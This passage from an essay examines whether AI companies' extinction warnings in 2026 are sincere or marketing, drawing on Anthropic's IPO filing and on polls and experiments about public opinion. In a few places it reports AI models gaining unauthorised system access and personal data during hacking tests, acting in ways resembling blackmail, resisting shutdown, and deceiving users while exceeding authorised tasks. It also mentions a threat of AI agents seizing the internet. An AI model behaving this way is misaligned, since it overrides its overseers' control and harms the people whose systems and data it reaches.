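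Zuckerberg, Mensch and Huang support Lovely's point that more executives would preach doom if it were a good way to sell. They are weaker evidence against the milder claim that warnings happen to help sales, because Zuckerberg can benefit from other people's warnings while complaining about their tone.

### Warnings and money in the same fortnight

In June 2026, AI companies' warnings clearly coincided with their fundraising. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about two weeks, both companies published papers warning that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models so far, gave developers free tools, and filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on June 1. In May, its researchers had published an agenda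 for dealing with an "intelligence explosion", and investors had valued the company at $965 billion. The New Republic article adds that OpenAI had recently let current and former staff sell shares, and that more than 600 of them made $6.6 billion, an average of about $11 million each.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, said the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to answer the public backlash against AI (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, 2026). Most critics say that danger impresses buyers because it implies power. Marcus, by contrast, describes companies trying to look responsible to people who are already frightened, which would give them a reason to talk about safety but no reason to frighten anyone further.

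The June fortnight alone is weak evidence, since these companies are always close to a launch or a funding round. Comparing what Amodei said while investors were deciding whether to invest with what he said at other times is more useful. His hopeful essay of October 2024 appeared while Anthropic was seeking funding. In November 2026 he recorded a video for the roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before an IPO. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) quotes him hoping in the video for "an age of miracles" and saying that the company must manage the risks carefully. Eleven days after the shares began trading, he published an essay of more than 4,000 words calling for an industry-wide slowdown and announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model.

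So investors heard mostly about AI's promised benefits before they invested and about a slowdown afterwards. We would expect a company that thought fear raised its share price to do the reverse. Anthropic may have withheld news of the slowdown until it had the money, and nobody outside the company can rule that out, but it would have done so only if it thought the news would put investors off.

Amodei's warning in September fits the cynical reading better. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that, two months before the listing, he warned that AI might be able to direct a mass of agents and seize control of the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months. The warning seems unlikely to have been meant to calm investors. However, Coxon's resignation had just made the subject unavoidable, and Altman and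 Musk were talking about it as well.

Frightening talk can also help a company explain its business decisions, as with OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman gave safety as a reason and thought it an "ill-advised moment" for an IPO. But in late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had already reported that OpenAI was considering a delay because Altman was holding out for a trillion-dollar valuation. Both reasons may be genuine, but concern for humanity is a more dignified explanation than waiting for a better price, and a company that talks about danger can always give it.

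### What investors wanted to hear

Some reports from the summer suggest that investors found the alarm a nuisance. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026) describes an "apocalypse premium", the extra attention and valuation a company gets for seeming dangerous as well as useful. According to the article, this premium had become a liability by June because purchasing managers did not want to be responsible for choosing a reckless supplier, and some of the more sober investors had asked founders, off the record, to stop terrifying customers. The article predicted that companies would quietly stop using the word "existential" and start talking about reliability.

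This evidence is thin. The article cites Cal Newport for the request to founders, names none of the investors, and comes from a content-marketing firm with an interest in telling brands how to talk. Its prediction also did not hold up well, since Amodei warned about the internet three months later and Anthropic's IPO filing included the word "existential".

Analysts who spoke on the record were mostly unbothered. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quotes Naveen Sarma of the ratings agency S&P answering "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings helped the companies. He argued that if AI is dangerous enough, businesses and governments can't put off buying AI to defend themselves against it. He also said all the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

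Singh's argument is more specific than the general idea that calling AI dangerous makes it sound powerful. It is most plausible for computer security, where a bank might well buy an AI system to find its weaknesses before somebody else's AI does. It is hard to see how the argument would work for extinction, because subscribing to a chatbot can't protect a company against superintelligence.

Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some other investors feared the doom talk would provoke the White House into taking a stake in the company, which would shrink other shareholders' stakes. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, worried much more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that led the security company CrowdStrike to lose a good part of its market value.

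Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 on November 18. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that the company had expected $70 to $78, that it increased the number of shares from 825 million to 980 million, and that the sale valued it at $1.5 trillion. The IPO raised $81 billion, more than any before it. Anthropic's valuation had therefore risen by about 55% since May, during a summer and autumn of resignations, warnings and talk of extinction.

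The warnings didn't scare investors away, but this doesn't mean they attracted them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which he considered disappointing by Anthropic's standards. Growth like this is enough to explain a high share price. If fear added a premium, Anthropic should have looked expensive beside other AI companies of similar size and growth. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* found that even a $2 trillion valuation would have been modest by the standards of AI shares already on the market. This doesn't disprove the premium, because many other things affect a share price, but nobody has yet found one.

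The doubters gave ordinary reasons. Will Hobbs, an investment manager who thought the valuation too high, told Krudy it was uncertain how large the market would be and how well Anthropic could keep competitors out.

### What Anthropic told people who could sue

Before an American IPO, a company must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. The Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy the shares sue if the prospectus contains a false statement about something important or leaves out a fact they needed. Executives can exaggerate in an essay or an interview without much consequence, but not in a prospectus. The State of AI makes this point in a later article, adding that existential risk had until then been an unusually safe subject for Anthropic to discuss.

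The same law encourages companies to list every danger their lawyers can think of, because investors who lose money to a disclosed risk will find it hard to argue that they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A risk's inclusion in a prospectus is therefore good evidence that the company's lawyers consider it possible, but it reveals little about how likely its executives think it is.

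Anthropic's list of risk factors still runs to 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The closest it comes to warning of extinction is a conditional statement, quoted by Ortutay, that advanced systems without enough safeguards "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy. Anthropic acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warns that losses from a catastrophe caused by AI could exceed what the entire insurance industry can cover.

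These passages have an odd tone because the law requires companies to describe the danger to shareholders. After describing systems that might act "independently and at scale without human intervention", Anthropic adds that such behavior could adversely affect its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second kind of prospectus to cover them.

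Mills calls the list the wildest in the history of IPOs. But Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and takes the danger of extinction seriously, found only brief mentions of existential risk, in sentences that avoid naming anyone responsible. He thought the company was trying to sound as normal as possible. They can both be right, since Mills compares the filing with those of other companies and Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which makes the filing's phrase "could adversely affect our business" seem rather mild.

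The most informative parts describe past events, because a court could check them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed settings and reached somebody's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also reported that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. An executive who privately thought all this was just for show would be taking a needless legal risk by including it.

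One passage does read like the pitch critics describe. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders call AI a way to harness cognition itself and write that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". They are presenting danger as a measure of power. But they go on to say that Anthropic exists to help the world avoid that danger, and Ortutay notes that the company courts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. It offers them a safer supplier of a frightening technology, which works only if customers believe both that the technology is frightening and that Anthropic handles it better than its competitors do.

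### Book clubs and safeguards

Companies advertise AI to households without frightening them. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, often the empowerment of people starting their own businesses. In the ads he describes, people let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or help with a eulogy. He argues that advertisers have to make something artificial seem authentic enough for such personal jobs. The lack of extinction warnings in the ads is a problem for his own theory that these warnings help to sell AI, because advertisers spend heavily on finding out what works. They may think the news already supplies enough warnings, but more probably they think that telling viewers a product might kill them would put them off it.

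Executives have also spent the year trying to calm the public. Wilkins, drawing on reporting by *Wired*, describes technology leaders who blame hostility to AI on a lack of trust and think better messages can fix it. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises an abundance that everyone can share. When Coxon's resignation drew attention weeks before the IPO, Anthropic stressed its testing for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Even Hubinger said that current models posed little danger and that he was worried about superintelligence.

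Hubinger's distinction helps explain how a company can warn about AI while selling it. If the dangerous system is always a future one, a customer can take the warning seriously and still subscribe to today's model. Newport's imaginary Ford, by contrast, was warning about trucks it already sold.

Anthropic nevertheless treats public hostility as a threat to its income. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would call the backlash against AI a key risk. The published version lists local opposition to data centres as a risk, and warns that an accident at any AI company could turn the public and governments against all of them. A company will list almost any risk, as Ritter says, but listing this one would be strange if Anthropic's business model depended on frightening people.

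### What the warnings have cost

On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers argue that competitors whose leaders all publicly support slowing down have in effect agreed to restrict supply, which antitrust law forbids. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety together.

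In a second suit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, they rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity. When executives say publicly that a product might kill everyone, opponents can use those statements in court to challenge its sale.

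Meta is a defendant in the November case even though Zuckerberg complains about talk of doom, so avoiding such talk did not protect the company. It is not a defendant in the antitrust case, which concerns only companies whose leaders had called for restraint. Both suits may fail, and the sums at stake are unknown. But the antitrust defendants, at least, face legal costs because they spoke up.

Anthropic's reputation for caution has also exposed it to criticism. Coxon joined the company earlier in the year because of that reputation, then resigned and denounced the company. Shortly before trading began, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and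 that the organisers accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. They also cited its decision in February to drop its promises to pause on its own if necessary. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Nobody organised a comparable statement about Mistral. A company that asks people to trust it over its competitors gives them a standard to hold it to, and many of Anthropic's critics here agreed with it about the danger.

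Governments have also imposed costs, though these are harder to blame on warnings about AI. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its two leading models, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that this slowed its revenue growth that month. The company is also fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let the military use its models for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous weapons. That refusal put government business at risk, which suggests that Anthropic will sometimes risk losing money for its principles, but it is weak evidence of whether its leaders believe AI could cause human extinction.

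The hardest test is whether a company will hold back a product. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in tests of alignment, which is how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up sales by shelving it, but perhaps not many, because a model that lies and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

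Anthropic delayed the training of its next model at the end of that month. Training will start in January at the earliest, at least six weeks later than planned. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as wanting "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security and safety work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, although Amodei thinks the law should require about 60 to 90.

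These are real sacrifices for a company in a race, but they may not achieve much. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo runs, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect may be small partly because Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime. If Amodei thinks there is at least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity, a few days is a very small response. He would say that one company can't do much more alone, and that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first.

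*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the company announced the delay. That is about $100 billion at the valuation Anthropic had on listing. The warning may not explain the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may well have been responding to them. Investors may also have liked the news that the company would make its models harder to steal, or have concluded, like the forecasters, that a six-week delay would change very little.

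### Which sales thesis survives

The idea that executives invent the danger to make money fits this record badly. Amodei was most cheerful in the video he made for investors. Anthropic disclosed its models' misbehaviour in a document that carries legal liability, and its leaders kept warning after the September lawsuit had made such statements evidence. A cynic could still point to the June fortnight and to how little the delay will change, but a cynical executive with $81 billion in the bank could easily have said nothing.

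The milder thesis, that sincere warnings also help sales, is better supported, although its supporters are usually wrong about how this works. There is little evidence that fear itself brings in money. Advertisers avoid it, Anthropic lists public hostility as a risk, and most investors seem not to care. A reputation for being careful with something dangerous does seem to help, because it attracts business customers and, for a while, people like Coxon. That gives a company reason to keep drawing attention to the danger and to describe its own products as the safe ones.

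None of this shows that the companies act as people would if they fully believed their warnings. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if it fails at this. Its leaders want governments to slow this same process down. He also notes that the founders will keep control of the company through a special class of shares, so ordinary shareholders could not easily stop them from ordering a much longer delay. So far the founders have not ordered a delay that cost shareholders a noticeable amount.

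## Whether warnings from AI companies change public opinion

Whether AI companies warn for profit or from conviction, the public may take little notice. Researchers can test for an effect by comparing polls from before and after a prominent warning, or by showing a warning to some people and not others. September 2026 suits the first method because one warning reached a huge audience on a known date and five pollsters surveyed Americans about AI before the month ended.

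### The warning and its audience

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he was leaving the industry altogether. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He wrote that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop this kind of AI.

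Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that Coxon's announcement got 142 million views on X in about a day and a half. Far fewer Americans than that will have read it, because X can count the same reader several times and has users worldwide. But the story also reached newspapers, television and Congress. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually talks about beating China, called the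 risks "dangerous and frightening". Within days, Amodei had published his call for a slowdown, Altman and Musk had supported it, and President Trump had dismissed the fears.

VandeHei and Allen point out that Amodei and others had been giving them similar warnings for years. They attribute the reaction this time to tone and timing. Coxon was accusing the companies, which is different from a chief executive describing a product's risks. Americans heard his accusation together with Hubinger's agreement and the executives' appeals for restraint, two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. If opinion changed that month, we can't tell from polls which of these changed it.

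### How big a difference has to be

Two polls will usually give different results even if nobody has changed their mind, because each pollster questions a different sample of people. Suppose half the public holds some opinion and two pollsters each question 1,770 people, as Yahoo/YouGov did in October 2025. The standard error of each poll, which is its typical sampling error, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,770, or about 1.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two polls is √2 times as large, or about 1.7 points. If opinion hasn't changed, the difference will be within 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.3 points, 95% of the time. A rise from 50% to 52% could therefore easily be due to chance, while a rise from 50% to 55% would probably be real.

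This calculation assumes that the pollster chose people at random and counted everyone equally. In practice, pollsters give some answers more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the results less precise. A random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of error of 2.1 points, but the AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, gives 2.9 points for its September poll of that size. Two such polls would have to differ by about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

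Differences caused by wording can be much larger. Between March 19 and 23, 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans how concerned they were about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Just over a week later, YouGov gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them choose as many as they liked. 47% chose "concerned", 54% "cautious" and 38% "skeptical". The two figures for concern were 33 points apart, though chance would rarely separate polls of these sizes by more than about five. Concern had almost certainly not fallen that far in a week. Someone who is mildly uneasy will say "somewhat concerned" when offered a scale, but may prefer "cautious" when that word is on the list. The samples also differed, since Quinnipiac telephones people at random and YouGov uses an opt-in panel. If the YouGov poll had come first and a frightening news story had appeared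 between the two, the gap would have looked like a sharp rise in public concern.

### What the September polls found

The first poll began five days after Coxon resigned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* on September 13–15. Asked how great a risk there was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% said this was "almost certain", 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points applies to a purely random sample of that size, so the real uncertainty is greater.

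Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes from this poll that most of the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying". But respondents were judging a risk, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified of it. A single poll also can't show that opinion has changed, so it doesn't support the word "now" in the headline.

The 63% in *Politico*'s September poll doesn't by itself show that fear of extinction had risen sharply since June, when a poll by The Argument, reported by Jain, found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Someone who agrees with Hubinger and puts the chance at a little over 10% could truthfully have told The Argument that extinction was unlikely and told *Politico* that the risk was moderate or even significant. Depending on which answers we count, *Politico*'s poll shows that 17%,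 37% or 63% of Americans think AI may well destroy humanity, and only the last of these figures is dramatically higher than June's.

The AP-NORC poll of September 24–28 and the Quinnipiac University Poll from March also aren't directly comparable, because they asked different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was moving faster than they expected. People can be surprised by AI's speed without objecting to it, or object to it without being surprised. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a 62-year-old woman in Albuquerque who expects AI to keep progressing quickly and says that the speed "doesn't really bother me".

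In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. On a question repeated from March, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%.

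| Poll | Answer | September 2026 | Nearest earlier result | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released September 30 | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | 53% | 55% in March 2026 | Yes |
| YouGov, liberals | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61% | 42% in April 2023 | Yes |
| YouGov, conservatives | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 44% | 45% in April 2023 | Yes |
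| Politico, September 13–15 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% | 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely in May–June 2026 | No |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 51% said AI was moving faster than they expected in March 2026 | No |

Only Quinnipiac's harm question lets us compare answers to the same wording from a few months before the warnings and a few weeks after them. It shows no rise. The margin of error in March was 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the true change was between a fall of about seven points and a rise of about three. A small rise is therefore possible, but a large jump in the number of people who expect AI to harm them is very unlikely.

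But the question is not well suited to detecting the effect of Coxon's warning, because he was warning of a catastrophe that might happen in the next few years, while Quinnipiac asked about people's daily lives. Someone who read his announcement and began to worry about extinction might still expect AI to help with everyday tasks such as shopping. The survival question would have been a much better test if Quinnipiac had also asked it in March. Pollsters often write new questions in response to the news, which leaves them without an earlier result for comparison.

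YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests a larger effect. Its poll for *The Economist* ran from September 18 to 21, and the title describes a rise in concern that Quinnipiac's harm question did not detect. YouGov's article on British opinion after a week of warnings is titled *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Worry about AI's risks may therefore have grown in September even though people's expectations for their own lives did not. This would fit the subject of the warnings, but it would not show that they caused the rise, because the same weeks brought more news of AI systems misbehaving.

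Public opinion had already shifted substantially before the public heard of Coxon. Quinnipiac University polls found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share of employed Americans who worried that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs came out early in that period, so it may have contributed. But the share of Americans who used AI to research things they were curious about also rose, from 37% to 51%, and many of them could have formed their own opinions about how it might affect office work.

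Pollsters also asked in September what people wanted done. In *Politico*'s poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted development to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development, not stop it. These results probably seem to disagree because *Politico* made people choose between pausing and continuing. When Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose a pause in *Politico*'s poll would probably have accepted a slowdown.

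Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Even after a month of talk about machines escaping control, 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose the agents. Anthropic's survey had found the same ranking at the end of 2025. AI companies' warnings about losing control of AI don't seem to have persuaded most people that this is the main danger.

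But people don't always separate these fears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate. He then brought up *The Terminator*. Pollsters would record him as worried about jobs or about killer robots, depending on what they asked.

### Liberals, conservatives and the warnings

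The largest change on any repeated poll question was a 19-point rise among liberals in YouGov's polls. That is far too large to be due to chance, but the two polls were taken more than three years apart, so the rise could have come before Coxon's resignation.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives some reason to think that much of Democrats' turn against AI came before September 2026. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the national figure stayed near 46%.

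The explanation may be political. In each survey the president's party was the more confident one, the Democrats in late 2024 and the Republicans in August 2026. Democrats may now associate AI with an administration they dislike and with the technology executives who support it, and Republicans have heard their president dismiss the danger. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that the public tends to move together when leaders of both parties agree, and that the people who follow politics most closely move apart when the leaders disagree. The statement of May 2023 caused no obvious party quarrel, and YouGov found liberals and conservatives about equally worried that spring. By 2026 Trump was rejecting the warnings, although Cruz and some other Republicans took them seriously.

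The size of the party gap depends on the question. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, and the two groups were equally likely to call destruction almost certain. In YouGov's poll for the *Economist* a few days later, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. Republicans seem willing to accept that AI might be dangerous but are less likely to consider the danger grave.

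In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow reports similar shares in both parties. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Because the two parties respond so differently to the warnings, we would expect a much wider gap if warnings were the main reason people wanted rules.

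Engagious (2026), an American firm that tests political messages, found more direct evidence of this in August. Its respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophic risks. The policies included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, tighter export controls on chips and a greater say for citizens over data centres. The firm also tried to persuade people to worry about catastrophe by pointing out that Musk, Altman and Amodei had all warned of it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

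This fits the pattern in YouGov's polls, but it doesn't show that the three names were the reason. Liberals were already more worried about AI, and people tend to be easier to convince of what they already half believe. To find out whether the messenger matters, researchers would have to give the same warning to randomly chosen groups and change only the name attached to it.

### What experiments add

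The main weakness of September's polls is that they had no comparison group, because everyone in the country lived through the same events that month. Experiments avoid this by choosing at random who reads a warning, so any later difference between the groups must come from the warning or from chance.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read headlines about its benefits or about harm it was already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different kinds of harm.

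Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation and other present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about these harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the claim that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. At least while answering a questionnaire, people seem able to add a new worry without giving up an old one.

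The experiments can't show whether the warnings distract officials, who have limited time and money. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't set out to test whether people respond differently when the head of an AI company gives the warning.

A much smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), followed people through a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superintelligence could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

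About 180 people attended. Before and after the event, they could take an anonymous survey on their phones, in which they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints. The researchers could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

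The average estimate in this group rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but that is a move of only one answer range.

How much people already knew about the subject made a clear difference.

| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
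|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The apparent reversal among experts comes from two people, so it may well be chance. The decline across the other groups is stronger evidence. It also makes sense, because people who have heard an argument many times have already decided what they think of it. Kestin and Soares found that the groups started the evening with similar estimates.

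But the study has serious weaknesses as evidence about the public. The participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024. No comparison group heard a different talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the occasion called for it, and nobody asked them again a month later. Both authors were also on stage, and one was promoting his book. They acknowledge most of these problems.

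The study also measured the effect of an hour with Soares, who wants to stop the companies from building superintelligence. That is not much like reading a few lines from Altman on a phone. If it took an hour of argument to move a sympathetic audience by six points, a headline from an AI company would probably move the average American less, and not for long.

Together, these studies suggest why warnings can affect people in an experiment while national polls hardly move. A warning seems to affect people most when they haven't heard it before. Hardly anyone had heard these warnings in early 2023, and Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points in a year. By September 2026 the public had been exposed to them for more than three years. Even so, 19% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll that March that they knew hardly anything about AI, so there were still people for Coxon to reach.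 Repeated warnings may also sustain fear without increasing it. We can't observe how opinion would have changed if the companies had stopped issuing warnings in 2023.

### Believing people you don't trust

It seems odd that the leaders of AI companies could frighten people who trust them so little. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot.

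*Politico*'s poll suggests that the public doesn't distrust everything the companies' leaders say. The Express Tribune reports that about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity believe their own warnings. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. If the two polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think they mean their warnings.

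People have good reason to make this distinction. We expect a company to praise its product whether or not the product is good, so praise gives us little information. A company that says its product may be dangerous appears to be speaking against its own interest, which makes the claim more believable. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this idea by attributing arguments to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unconvincing when he argued for weakening the powers of the law, which would have benefited him. When he argued for strengthening them, he was at least as convincing as the prosecutor.

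This explanation works only if people think the warning is against the speaker's interest. Critics such as Seymour and Ng say it isn't, and anyone who agrees with them should treat the warning like any other advertisement. So far, the critics have persuaded only about a quarter of the public. *Politico* also made people choose between sincerity and marketing, so they could not choose Serazio's view that a warning can be both.

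Distrust may even make a warning more frightening. Hubinger's reply to Coxon gave an alarming estimate, 10%, and a reassurance that Anthropic was trying its best. The reassurance might have comforted readers who trusted Anthropic, but those who didn't would believe only the estimate. They could reasonably become both more afraid of AI and more hostile to Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen describe the companies' problem in much the same way. When the companies tell Americans that AI could become vastly more powerful, the obvious response is to ask, "Then why are you racing to build it?"

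If this is right, the people with the least confidence in AI should be the most receptive to warnings from the companies that make it. The surveys from August 2026 are at least consistent with that. Rutgers University found that Democrats were less confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest. In Engagious's test, liberals found the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei convincing, while conservatives were less easily frightened by them.

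Coxon had less of a credibility problem than the companies did. He had left Anthropic, given up shares there and accused his former employers of acting irresponsibly, so a reader who disliked AI companies had reason to listen to him. Many of the Americans who became more worried that month may have done so without believing anything an AI company said.

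## Whether the companies' claims held up when others checked them

Outsiders have been able to check some of the AI companies' most striking claims. If those claims are mostly hype, the checks should keep finding that the technology does less than the companies said. The first well-known case dates from 2019, when few people outside the field had heard of OpenAI.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

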